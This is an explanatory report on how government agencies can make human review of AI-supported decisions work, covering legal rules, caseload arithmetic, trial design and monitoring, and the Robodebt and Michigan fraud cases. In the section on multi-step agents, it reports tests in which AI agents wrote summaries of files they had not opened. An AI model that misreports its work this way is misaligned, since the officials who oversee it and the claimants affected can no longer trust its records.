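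In the US, OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets requirements for federal AI uses labelled high-impact. Agencies must train operators to interpret and act on the system's output, and provide human oversight and intervention suited to the use. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would seriously obstruct critical work.

| Rule | Reviewer's competence | Reviewer's authority | What counts as enough involvement |
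|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Necessary competence and training | Can disregard, reverse or stop the system | Effective oversight while the system is in use |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | Enough that the decision isn't "solely" automated |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | "Meaningful" involvement |
| Canada's Directive | Training to review, explain and oversee | Makes the final decision at the two highest levels | Human involvement during the process at those levels |
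| US memorandum M-25-21 | Training to interpret and act on the output | Can intervene | Oversight suited to the use |

The AI Act is the most specific about what a reviewer must be able to do, and the UK Act comes closest to requiring that she actually review the case. None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. The "support" required by Article 26 could include enough time, but the article doesn't define the term. The Commission still has to publish guidelines on how agencies should apply the article.

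### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, collected examples of failed human review in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The *TechDispatch* adopts four conditions for effective review from Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to overrule it, and the intention to protect the people affected. To meet these conditions, an agency needs to appoint competent reviewers, give them access to the record, enough time, and real power to change a decision, and not penalize them for slowness or disagreement.

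An examiner who sees only the software's summary of the warehouse worker's file can check whether the summary makes sense, but she can't discover the scan it left out. She needs searchable copies of the original pages and the version of the rules that the software applied. If she has to ask another team for the file, she will probably ask only when something looks wrong, and the summary can look complete without the scan.

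How much time a reviewing official needs depends on the question. In an example from the EDPS, someone reviewing photographs of drivers can confirm in a moment that a picture shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. An examiner can confirm a date of birth in seconds but may need a quarter of an hour to compare two doctors' reports. Agencies usually buy software to speed up decisions, so a manager may have promised the time savings to someone else before anyone has measured how long the checks take.

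Competence includes knowing how to interpret and use a system's output. In Spain's Basque Country, a tool originally developed for the police gives judges a score for the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS describes reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the scores, were unsure how to use them in their decisions, and in some cases followed the recommendation without examining it. Judges who cannot interpret a score have no basis for disagreeing with it, even though they have full legal authority to do so.

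*Power to change the decision.* From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally override the result, but according to the European Union's TechDispatch, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. These advisers would have satisfied a legal requirement for a human with the power to overrule the system, but that requirement would not have helped the people they advised.

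Officials also need to know that careful work won't count against them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generated debt notices, many of them wrong. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many staff processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded the number of notices issued. They had the power and knowledge to stop a wrong notice, but doing so would have lowered the figures their managers judged them on.

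Extra paperwork can also penalize an examiner for disagreeing, though much less obviously than a missed target does. If she can accept a recommendation with one click but has to fill in a ten-minute form to reject it, each rejection uses up two thirds of the 15 minutes she needs to check another case fully. The agency therefore has to set caseloads that leave time for recording reasons, whether she agrees or disagrees. It should also judge examiners partly on the quality of a sample of their decisions, so that closing cases quickly isn't the only way to do well.

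### Forty cases in a day

Suppose an official has to sign 40 AI-supported decisions in a 420-minute working day. Checking a case fully against the file takes 15 minutes, so she can check 28 cases and only glance at the other 12. The software is wrong in 10% of cases, an average of four errors a day. She catches 60% of the errors in the cases she checks fully and 10% in the rest.

**errors caught = (28 × 10% × 60%) + (12 × 10% × 10%) = 1.68 + 0.12 = 1.8**

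The other 2.2 errors go out each day with her signature, or about 480 wrong decisions in a year of 220 working days. The true result would be slightly worse, because even a glance takes some time. If she also rejects 5% of the correct recommendations among the 28 cases she checks, she creates about 1.3 new errors a day, so her review prevents only about half an error a day overall.

The agency could try to improve this in several ways. The table leaves out the correct recommendations she rejects.

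| Change | Software errors per day | Errors caught | Errors that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Time to check all 40 cases fully | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Choosing the 28 cases so that they contain 90% of the errors | 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Training that raises the share caught in full checks to 80% | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Software that is wrong in only 5% of cases | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Checking every case would take ten hours, or 43% more staff time, and 1.6 errors would still go out each day. Better training would achieve about the same without extra time on each case, if it can raise the catch rate that much. Halving the software's error rate helps most in this example. The official then catches fewer errors because there are fewer to catch, so an agency shouldn't treat a falling number of corrections as a sign that its reviewers are getting worse.

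Raising the caseload greatly increases the number of wrong decisions. If a manager raises the official's target from 40 cases a day to 60, she can still check only 28 fully and has to glance at the other 32. The software now makes six errors a day and she catches two, so four wrong decisions go out instead of 2.2. The number of wrong decisions almost doubles, although the total number of decisions rises by only half.

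She signs the 12 cases she only glances at just as she signs the other 28, but it's doubtful that a glance counts as meaningful involvement under UK law. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were making the decisions itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. An agency that can't fully check all 40 cases could at least record which ones received a full check. It could then reserve full checks for refusals and uncertain cases, and apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions to the rest.

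An agency can also work out its staffing from the time a check takes. At 15 minutes per check, one official can review 28 cases a day, so 1,000 cases a day would need about 36 officials. If the agency planned for 40 cases per official, it would budget for only 25 officials. That is 11 too few, and the shortage would show up only as unchecked decisions.

### Green's case against relying on human review

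Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human review can do more harm than good. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green first objects that all of them depend on people being able to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and the evidence suggests people mostly can't.

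His second objection is that if review doesn't work, requiring it creates a false sense of security. An agency can justify using a flawed algorithm that it couldn't justify using without a reviewer. When a decision turns out to be wrong, the supplier and the agency's managers can blame the official who signed it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

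The workload example shows how review can make a flawed system look acceptable. Suppose officials working without software would get 5% of decisions wrong, or two in every 40. With the software and review, they get 2.2 in every 40 wrong. The agency can truthfully report that its reviewers catch almost two errors a day, yet people would get slightly better decisions without the system. If the agency introduced software with a 10% error rate only because it could promise review, that promise has made decisions worse.

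The EDPS gives a medical example that fits this argument. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. IBM assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so. The EDPS relies on a single blog post for this account, so the example illustrates the argument but isn't strong evidence for it.

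### Replies to Green

One reply to Green's first objection is that people can review algorithms well under the right conditions. The child protection workers in Allegheny County often noticed when a risk score was too low, and the social work teams in Colorado made better decisions with a score than without one. But the Los Angeles caseworkers' accuracy roughly halved when the chatbot was wrong, and most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled. The objection is therefore too broad if it means that people can't review algorithms at all.

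But the successful examples help most agencies less than they might seem to. The Colorado workers discussed each report in teams of about five, and the Allegheny workers could look up the correct records. An agency can't cite these results to justify relying on a single examiner who has ten minutes per case and only a summary to read. It would have to give its reviewers similar conditions or show that they catch errors without those conditions.

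Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. The warehouse worker may want to explain his job to someone who can understand the explanation and change the decision. He may also want a named person to be responsible for the decision. These are good reasons for a right to human intervention like the one in UK law, even if the software makes fewer errors than the official. But they don't justify introducing an inaccurate system, and they don't apply if the reviewer has no real power, because the worker would then be explaining his job to someone who can't help.

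Green's alternative is to move responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this for EU policy. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned human review works. Its case would then need democratic review and approval before the system could start.

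In the workload example, this would force the agency to measure the software's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate before launch. Anyone assessing the proposal could see that each official would issue 2.2 wrong decisions per day, and could compare this with decisions made without the software. The official can't see this rate because she doesn't know which errors she missed. An institution can also compare thousands of cases and find, for example, that a system wrongly refuses one group more often, which no official would notice from her own 40 cases.

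The AI Act already requires some oversight by institutions. Under Article 26, public authorities can't use a high-risk system that the provider should have registered but hasn't, and they must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must also tell people when a high-risk system is being used in decisions about them. Another article requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems. But the Act doesn't require an elected body to approve the system, or the agency to show that its reviewers can catch errors.

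Institutional oversight can fail for some of the same reasons as individual review, including reviewers' lack of power or access. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after exams were cancelled. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most, according to the European Union's TechDispatch. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was used. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and little engagement.

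Robodebt shows that warnings inside an institution aren't enough either. Australia's Royal Commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that its method of averaging people's income didn't comply with the law. Requiring democratic approval might not have stopped the scheme, since elected politicians championed it. Voters may also support a harsh fraud detection system because its targets are unpopular.

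Green's proposal would avoid some of these failures, because the institution would have to approve the system before it could run, a power Ofqual's advisers never had. But even a well-designed institution can't find the missing scan in one worker's file, so an agency still needs an examiner. The EDPS likewise treats human review as one safeguard among several. The useful part of Green's argument is that an agency relying on reviewers to make a system safe should have to show that they catch enough of its errors in the time they will actually have.

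### When the software takes many steps

All of this assumes that the official reviews one output per case. But an AI agent can carry out a series of actions before she sees anything, and the United Arab Emirates has a 2026 plan for government services that use agents.

Suppose an agent prepares the warehouse worker's claim. It identifies his doctors, requests their records, extracts the medical evidence, works out what his job involved, finds the current rule, compares the evidence with the rule and drafts the decision. At the first step, it overlooks a hospital he attended. Every later step may still be correct, so the draft quotes real records and applies the right rule. The examiner can check each quotation without finding the mistake, because the agent never requested the hospital's records.

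Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent takes ten steps, gets each right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, then:

**chance that the whole case is right = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%**

An agent that is almost perfect at each step can therefore have the same 10% error rate as the software in the workload example. This assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated and that the agent never corrects itself. An agent that rechecks its work could do better, but a misreading of the case at the start could cause errors at several steps.

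Having the examiner approve every step would be slow. At two minutes per step, ten steps would take 20 minutes, so she could review only 21 cases a day instead of 28. She would also see 210 approval requests a day, most of them for correct steps, and would probably start approving them without checking. The agency has to choose a few points where her attention matters most.

One such point is just before any step that the agency can't undo. A request to the worker's former employer reveals that he has applied for disability benefits, and the examiner can't take that back by rejecting the draft later. The same applies to a letter that starts an appeal deadline or an instruction to stop a payment. The EDPS makes a similar argument about systems that pick out people for police to arrest and search. An officer who reviews the case afterward may release the person but can't undo the arrest.

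Another point is where the agent settles a fact that later steps depend on, such as which hospitals treated the worker or what his job involved. The examiner could confirm both in a few minutes, before the agent starts on the medical evidence. If she corrects the job title then, the agent can rework everything that follows from it, whereas if she finds the mistake only in the draft letter, she has to work out which other parts it has affected.

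The agent should always stop at these points, regardless of its confidence level. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't recognize the limits of their abilities and may continue even after detecting uncertainty. The "stop" function required by Article 14 isn't enough by itself, because an agent might finish the case in a few minutes while the examiner is reading another file. The software should instead wait for her approval unless the next step is harmless and easy to reverse.

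The examiner also needs a reliable record of what the agent did. In the tests by Kozachek and Srivastava, agents often wrote summaries of files they hadn't opened, so she can't rely on the agent's own account. The software that runs the agent should record each search, document opened, message sent and value entered, and show her a short version with links to the details. A list of the hospitals the agent contacted, next to the list on the worker's application, would let her spot the missing hospital in seconds.

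Article 26 requires agencies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months may be too short for benefit decisions, because an appeal can easily take longer. The agency should keep the record until the deadline for appeals has passed and any appeal has ended, so that a judge can find out whether the agent asked for the missing records.

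It is harder to tell who is legally responsible when an agent does most of the work. If the agent decides when the worker's disability began and the examiner signs the finished letter, a court might apply the reasoning of the SCHUFA case and treat the agent's choice of date as the real decision. To make the examiner's involvement meaningful, the agency would have to show her the date as a separate question, with the evidence for each possible answer, and let her change it before the agent calculates the payment.

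## Testing the system and its users together before launch

An agency has to test its officials and the system together on realistic cases to find out whether the officials can catch the system's errors. Many agencies rely on evidence that is easier to collect, such as how well the model does alone, what users think of it, or how the new work compares with the old. A trial in Colorado included all of this evidence as well as a randomised comparison. The tool looked much better on the easier evidence than in the randomised comparison.

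### The Colorado unemployment insurance trial

When someone in Colorado claims unemployment insurance after quitting a job, an adjudicator has to find out why they left. She compares the claimant's account with the employer's. If the accounts conflict or leave something out, she sends one or both parties more questions, and this process can take weeks. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) describes a tool that Magesh, Martin and colleagues built and tested with the state's labour department to help write the questions.

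The tool used two small language models, both versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, because the claims data couldn't leave the department's computing environment. The researchers trained the models further on past claims handled by experienced adjudicators. One model read the claim and suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the claimant had fallen asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picked topics or typed her own instructions, and the other model drafted questions that she could edit, delete or add to.

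Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 old claims. They drafted questions for ten claims a week, alternating weeks with and without the tool. The researchers chose at random which came first for each person. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. One adjudicator was promoted partway through and didn't finish, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

Six reviewers from the department's quality team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing where each draft had come from. They saw drafts from the trial, drafts written by the model alone, and the questions the department had sent at the time.

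### What the tool changed

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only 4 seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). Reviewers also didn't clearly prefer the drafts written with it (p = 0.37). The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 40 seconds, so the tool might have saved half a minute per claim but almost certainly didn't save several minutes.

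Reviewers preferred the model's own drafts to the department's old questions by 54% to 31% in 90 comparisons. But they also preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the old questions, by 56% to 26% in 105 comparisons. If the department had introduced the tool and only compared new drafts with old ones, it would probably have credited the AI with an improvement that adjudicators also made without it.

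Reviewers preferred the adjudicators' drafts to the model's, whether or not the adjudicators had used the tool. This is in some tension with Magesh and colleagues' suggestion that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions. Adjudicators usually edited and improved the model's draft, but apparently only to the standard of what they would have written themselves. The editing helps explain why they saved so little time. They said the tool helped them quickly confirm that a simple claim needed few or no questions, but on complicated claims they spent the saved time fixing the draft.

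Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, based partly on the fact that adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time. However, an adjudicator can edit a draft without noticing what it leaves out. No claimant or employer answered the adjudicators' questions either, so the trial can't show whether the tool would lead to fewer rounds of questions or more accurate decisions.

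### Why the unaided drafts were so good

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for the quality of the unaided drafts. The department had selected the adjudicators, partly for their interest and availability, so they may have been more skilled than the people who wrote the old questions. The adjudicators also had no backlog, and their screen showed the whole claim in one place. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying their work (the Hawthorne effect).

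The trial can't separate these explanations. If the screen made the difference, the department could give it to everyone and leave out the AI. If the lack of pressure made the difference, the tool might help more in a busy office than it did in the trial. Rushed adjudicators would probably send the model's drafts with few changes, but those drafts may still be better than what they would write alone.

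Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to help for this reason, especially when a surge in claims forces agencies to hire inexperienced staff. This is plausible, but it depends on the result of 90 comparisons between the model's drafts and the old questions, which could be due to chance (p = 0.1). A further trial could test it directly by having a random half of the adjudicators work through a normal day's caseload both with and without the tool.

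Magesh and colleagues' most hopeful finding concerns just two adjudicators, who said the tool often helped them find topics they might have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool (p < 0.001, from 96 comparisons). Their drafts were worse than the other adjudicators' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. The researchers conclude that the tool may make adjudicators' work more consistent.

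But 96 comparisons of two people's work are weak evidence about anyone else. The researchers also formed this group from answers people gave after using the tool, so they selected people it had seemed to help. They suggest that less experienced adjudicators may benefit, but they didn't group people by experience. An agency that wants to test this should first score its staff on work done without AI, recruit enough people with low scores, and give the tool to a random half of them.

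### Randomising officials, cases, weeks or offices

The Colorado researchers randomised weeks rather than adjudicators because adjudicators differ so much that comparing two groups of them would have taken far more people. Each way of randomising has a different weakness.

| What the agency randomises | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | The control group has never used the system | Officials differ, so the test needs many of them |
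| Cases | The same official works with and without the system, so fewer officials are enough | What she learns from the system can affect her unaided cases |
| Weeks | Has the same advantage, and she doesn't have to keep switching | Has the same problem, and some weeks are busier than others |
| Offices | Colleagues who share advice are all in the same group | The test needs many offices |

The Los Angeles caseworker experiment and the Central Bank of Ireland trial randomised people, while the Dane County bail trial randomised cases that all went to one judge.

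A rough calculation shows why randomising officials takes so many of them. Suppose examiners get 80% of cases right without a system, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%. It would need about 900 decisions in each group if every decision were independent. But a careful examiner tends to be careful in all her cases, so 50 decisions by one person carry less information than 50 decisions by different people. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula:

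**decisions needed = decisions needed if independent × (1 + (decisions per official − 1) × similarity)**

Similarity here means how much more alike one official's results are than those of different officials, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even at a similarity of 0.05, an agency that asks each examiner to decide 50 cases would need about 3,100 decisions in each group, which means more than 60 examiners using the system and more than 60 working without it. The Colorado researchers had only eight people, so they had little choice but to compare each adjudicator with herself.

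When officials influence one another, it is better to assign whole offices to test groups than individual officials. An examiner who hears from a colleague in the other group that the software misreads handwriting may start checking for it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that groups can also affect each other by competing for something scarce, such as intensive care beds. In a test of a housing tool, officials in one group couldn't offer a flat that the other group had already given to a family.

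### How experience with the system changes the result

An official may use a system very differently in her hundredth case than in her first. She may have learned where it goes wrong, stopped checking it, or become so annoyed with it that she ignores it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects that a trial could measure:

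- The *immediate effect* is the difference the system makes the first time an official uses it.
- The *habituation effect* is the difference between an official who has used the system in every earlier case and one who is using it for the first time.
- The *global effect* compares an official who always has the system with one who never does. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
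- The *skilling effect* shows what happens when an official loses the system after using it for a while. If she then does worse than someone who never had it, she has lost skill.

For example, a system might raise an examiner's accuracy by 6 percentage points on her first day, then lower it by 8 points over the following year as she gets used to it. She would end up 2 points less accurate than if she had never had the system, even though a one-week trial would have supported launching it. A system can also confuse people at first but help them once they have learned to use it. In that case, the agency should let them practise on old files before they use it on live ones.

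Randomising cases can give the wrong answer even if the trial lasts long enough for habits to form. Suppose each case has two possible outcomes and a system recommends the right one 90% of the time. Examiners who have never seen its advice reach the same decision as the system in 70% of cases. Seeing the advice for the first time raises this to 75%, and using it in every case eventually raises it to 95%. If examiners agree with right and wrong recommendations equally often, using the system in every case eventually raises their accuracy from 66% to 86%, a global effect of 20 percentage points.

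If a trial shows examiners the advice in a random half of cases, they get half as much exposure to it as they would in constant use. In one of the models Wang and Baiocchi use, examiners' agreement would rise to only 85%, and the measured gain would be 12 points instead of 20. But if examiners grew tired of the system's mistakes and began to ignore it, the trial would make the system look better than it would be in constant use. An earlier test for such carry-over in the Dane County bail trial found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

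Carry-over could have affected the Colorado trial too. An adjudicator who learned from the tool to ask about workplace safety could have asked the same question in her next week without it, which would have made the tool look less useful. Each adjudicator also used the tool on only about 50 claims, too few to show how she would use it after a year.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some officials always have the system, some never do, and the rest either start or stop using it at different times. Comparing these groups lets an agency estimate all four effects, but it requires many officials. In their simulation of growing trust in a system, the design needed about 175 officials to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising cases did, even when experience strongly affected behaviour. When experience had a weak effect, it needed almost 3,700.

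A smaller agency would do better to give the system to a random half of its officials and keep the groups fixed for several months. It could then check for lost skill by having everyone decide a set of test cases without AI. The mathematics assumes that the system gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial, so it doesn't strictly cover LLM assistants, whose answers depend on what the official types. But officials' habits can also change when they use an assistant, so the same problem arises.

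### Large trials that asked people how much time they saved

The best-known government trials of AI assistants are much bigger than Colorado's but give weaker evidence. The UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months and reported that it saved them 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) called the methodology "robust".

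The 26-minute figure comes from a survey in which users picked a range for the time they thought they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The survey had no control group, and 7,115 of the 20,000 users replied. If the rest saved no time, the average would be about 9 minutes. The true average is probably between 9 and 26 minutes if the replies were accurate, but they may not have been. In Colorado, half the adjudicators thought the tool saved them time, but records of their work showed almost no difference.

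The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) went further by surveying 2,535 staff who didn't have the assistant as well as 1,716 who did. It estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. But staff had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and the estimate was only 10 to 12 minutes before the analysts adjusted for interest in AI. They measured that interest after people had been using the assistant for months, so the assistant may have changed their interest, and adjusting for it could distort the result.

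The 19 minutes also appears to be an average of the savings on eight separate tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. Those savings would total 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe and suggests that staff couldn't report their time accurately. The trial also left out frontline staff, such as those in job centres, so it provides little evidence about decisions on benefits.

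The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used a better measure of time saved. Staff kept a diary for a week, and the analysts counted time as lost when staff didn't use the assistant's output or did a task only because they had the assistant. On this measure, writing tasks still took less time, but scheduling and making images took more. The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with the assistant and five without.

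In that pilot, 72% of users were satisfied, but the department found no evidence that the time savings had made them more productive, and colleagues without the assistant hadn't noticed any improvement. Staff were asked to keep a diary of tasks and had to guess how long each would have taken without AI, and only 32% of them returned the diary. The Australian Government's *Evaluation findings* from its own trial report that checking and editing the assistant's output took up some of the time saved.

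These surveys can help an agency learn which tasks staff use an assistant for and what annoys them about it. To measure how much time the assistant saves, the agency should have the software record working time, including time spent on corrections, for officials with and without the assistant.

### A plan for testing before launch

Suppose an agency wants to test software that recommends whether to grant or refuse a disability claim. It can begin with old files whose correct outcomes experts have established, so that mistakes in the test don't harm anyone. It should use the same files to compare examiners working without the software, examiners working with it, and the software alone. Both groups of examiners need the same screen, the same access to records and a normal caseload, or the test will have the same problem as Colorado's.

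If the results are disappointing, the third comparison helps the agency find the cause. In each of these invented examples, examiners get 80% of cases right without the software.

| Examiners with the software | Software alone | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 84% | Move on to a small live trial with examiners reviewing the software's output |
| 84% | 90% | Find out why examiners reject so much good advice |
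| 80% | 70% | Improve the software, or leave the work to examiners |
| 76% | 85% | Stop, and look for what is misleading examiners on the screen or in their training |

For work without a single right answer, such as writing questions to a claimant, the agency can use blind comparisons like those in Colorado.

As in the skills test for examiners, the files should include errors the software is known to make. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, 50 ordinary files will contain only about five errors. The agency could use 50 files with 20 errors instead, but it would have to adjust the overall score. For example, examiners who get 95% right when the software is right and 50% right when it is wrong would score 77% on this test, but 90.5% at the software's normal error rate. Seeing so many errors may also make examiners more suspicious, so the agency should run a longer test with a normal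 error rate too.

The agency should report results separately for easy and difficult claims, and for each group that the software might treat differently. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claimants speak English at home and 100 don't. If the software raises accuracy from 84% to 88% for the first group but lowers it from 80% to 70% for the second, overall accuracy still rises from 83.6% to 86.2%. The test should include extra files from small groups so that the agency can measure their results properly.

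Before the test starts, the agency should write down what result would justify a launch. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough to justify one, because a small test can easily miss a real loss of accuracy. With 900 independent decisions in each group, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points. If accuracy rose by 1 point in the test, the software could still be making decisions 2.5 points less accurate. An agency that won't accept a loss of more than 2 points would need a larger test before launching.

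The plan should also set how many times managers will check the results. If they check five times and stop as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 14% chance of finding one even when the software changes nothing. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check brings this chance back to 5%.

If the software passes on old files, the agency can try it on a small, random share of new claims, where examiners face real pressure and claimants reply to real letters. Because mistakes now affect people, the agency should require less evidence to pause the trial than to expand it. It might pause as soon as experts find the same serious fault in two refusals, such as an outdated rule, but expand only on strong evidence of benefit. It should name in advance who decides, preferably someone whose budget doesn't depend on the software's expected savings.

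## Monitoring live use and recognising failure

A launch test covers one version of the software, one set of rules and one group of officials, all of which change later. An agency therefore has to keep measuring how many wrong decisions get through. The figures that are easiest to collect can look good even when the decisions are bad.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

For every case, the agency should store the software version, the facts the software used, its output, the pages the official opened, the final decision and any later correction. The agency can then calculate the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that officials do not follow.

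Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 claims with two possible outcomes, and each overrides 20 recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 150 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that were right | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 134 |

Office A has good software and careful officials, while Office B has poor software and almost no review. In both offices, officials override the software in 2% of cases, and 90% of those overrides are right. To tell the offices apart, the agency has to check cases where officials agreed with the software. If experts re-decided 100 randomly chosen cases of this kind from each office, they would find about 13 mistakes in Office B and probably none in Office A.

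### How other measures mislead

Average time per case can hide skipped checks. In the earlier example of 40 cases a day, the official averages about ten and a half minutes per case, which looks like steady work, but she only glances at 12 of them. The agency should look at the spread of times and at whether she opened the evidence. A long time on a case is weak evidence of a careful check, since she may have left the file open over lunch.

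Timestamps can also show that nobody reviewed a case. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes an unemployment fraud case that the agency's witness believed an examiner had decided. However, the log marked the final steps as automatic, and they took several seconds, outside office hours.

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contest. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) covers fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases. The agency then reviewed the 62,784 that nobody had appealed, and reversed about 70% of them. Appeals also take months, and hardly anyone appeals against a benefit granted by mistake. A successful appeal may not show that the official made an error, because the claimant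 may have brought new evidence.

Differences between officials are often due to chance. If 20 examiners each decide 50 cases and all have a true error rate of 10%, their measured rates could easily range from 2% to 18%. Some examiners also get harder cases. If the differences shrink after the software is introduced, examiners may be applying the rules more consistently, or they may all be copying the software.

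The number of errors an agency finds in a group depends on how many people it checks. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each include 50 people who were overpaid. If the agency checks 400 people at random in one group and 100 in the other, it will find about 20 overpayments in the first and five in the second. Software that learns from those raw counts could treat the first group as four times as risky, although both groups have the same overpayment rate. The agency needs to check the same share of each group or adjust the counts for the difference.

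### Testing officials with known-answer cases

After launch, the agency can measure how many AI errors officials catch by putting test cases into their ordinary work, each with a known correct answer and a deliberately wrong AI output. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

The software must withdraw each test case as soon as the official records her decision, before it sends a letter, changes a payment or adds anything to a person's record. It must also block requests to real doctors or employers while she works on the case. The agency should use invented claimants and test the withdrawal step before it plants the first case. Officials should know that the checks exist, but not which cases are tests, and the time they spend on test cases should count towards their workload.

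In an invented example, an agency plants 60 wrong outputs over three months and officials correct 42 of them. Their catch rate is 42 ÷ 60 = 70%. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different, so the agency calculates a 95% interval. The method behind it produces a range that contains the true rate about 95% of the time:

**interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

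*p* is the measured catch rate (0.7), *n* is the number of planted errors (60) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval for the catch rate is about 57% to 80%. If the software makes 100 errors a month, officials probably let about 30 through, but the number could be from 20 to 43.

If officials caught only 36 of 60 planted errors in the next three months, the fall from 70% to 60% could still be due to chance. The agency would need about 350 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. It also can't use this test to rank individuals, because 60 cases among 20 officials is only three each. If a few officials handled most of the test cases, the interval for the office's overall detection rate would be too narrow.

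As in training, the agency should also include correct outputs. Planted errors cover only the mistakes that someone thought of, so experts still need to re-decide a random sample of real cases.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's MiDAS system began operating in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees (fixed sequences of if-then rules) that the agency had written.

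When an employer's wage report didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the system recorded that she had committed fraud. It did the same if she ticked certain answers, even if she said she hadn't meant to give false information. It then sent the notices, added a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and collected the money from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who hadn't answered a questionnaire, got a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

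Staff could carry out every step except generating the questionnaire, but they used the same logic trees as the software, so a conscientious examiner who followed the trees would reach the same wrong result.

The consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to have an examiner review the decisions MiDAS recommended. It had also suggested redesigning the questionnaire so that people wouldn't think replying was voluntary. Instead, the agency let the software decide many cases alone, and its new form didn't warn people that failing to reply would count as fraud. But CSG had also encouraged the agency to make staff less reluctant to find fraud, and to spread a claimant's earnings evenly over time when it had no better figures.

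Correction was slow partly because many people learned of the findings only after the 30-day appeal deadline. Protesting on time didn't always stop collection. The Supreme Court of Michigan's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman learned in December 2014 that he supposedly owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. In September it declared its findings "null and void" and later returned the money.

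The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. A state audit the following April found that the agency needed to better explain why it was accusing people, FOX 17 (2016) reported. By the time the agency finished its own review in August 2017, the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press (2017).

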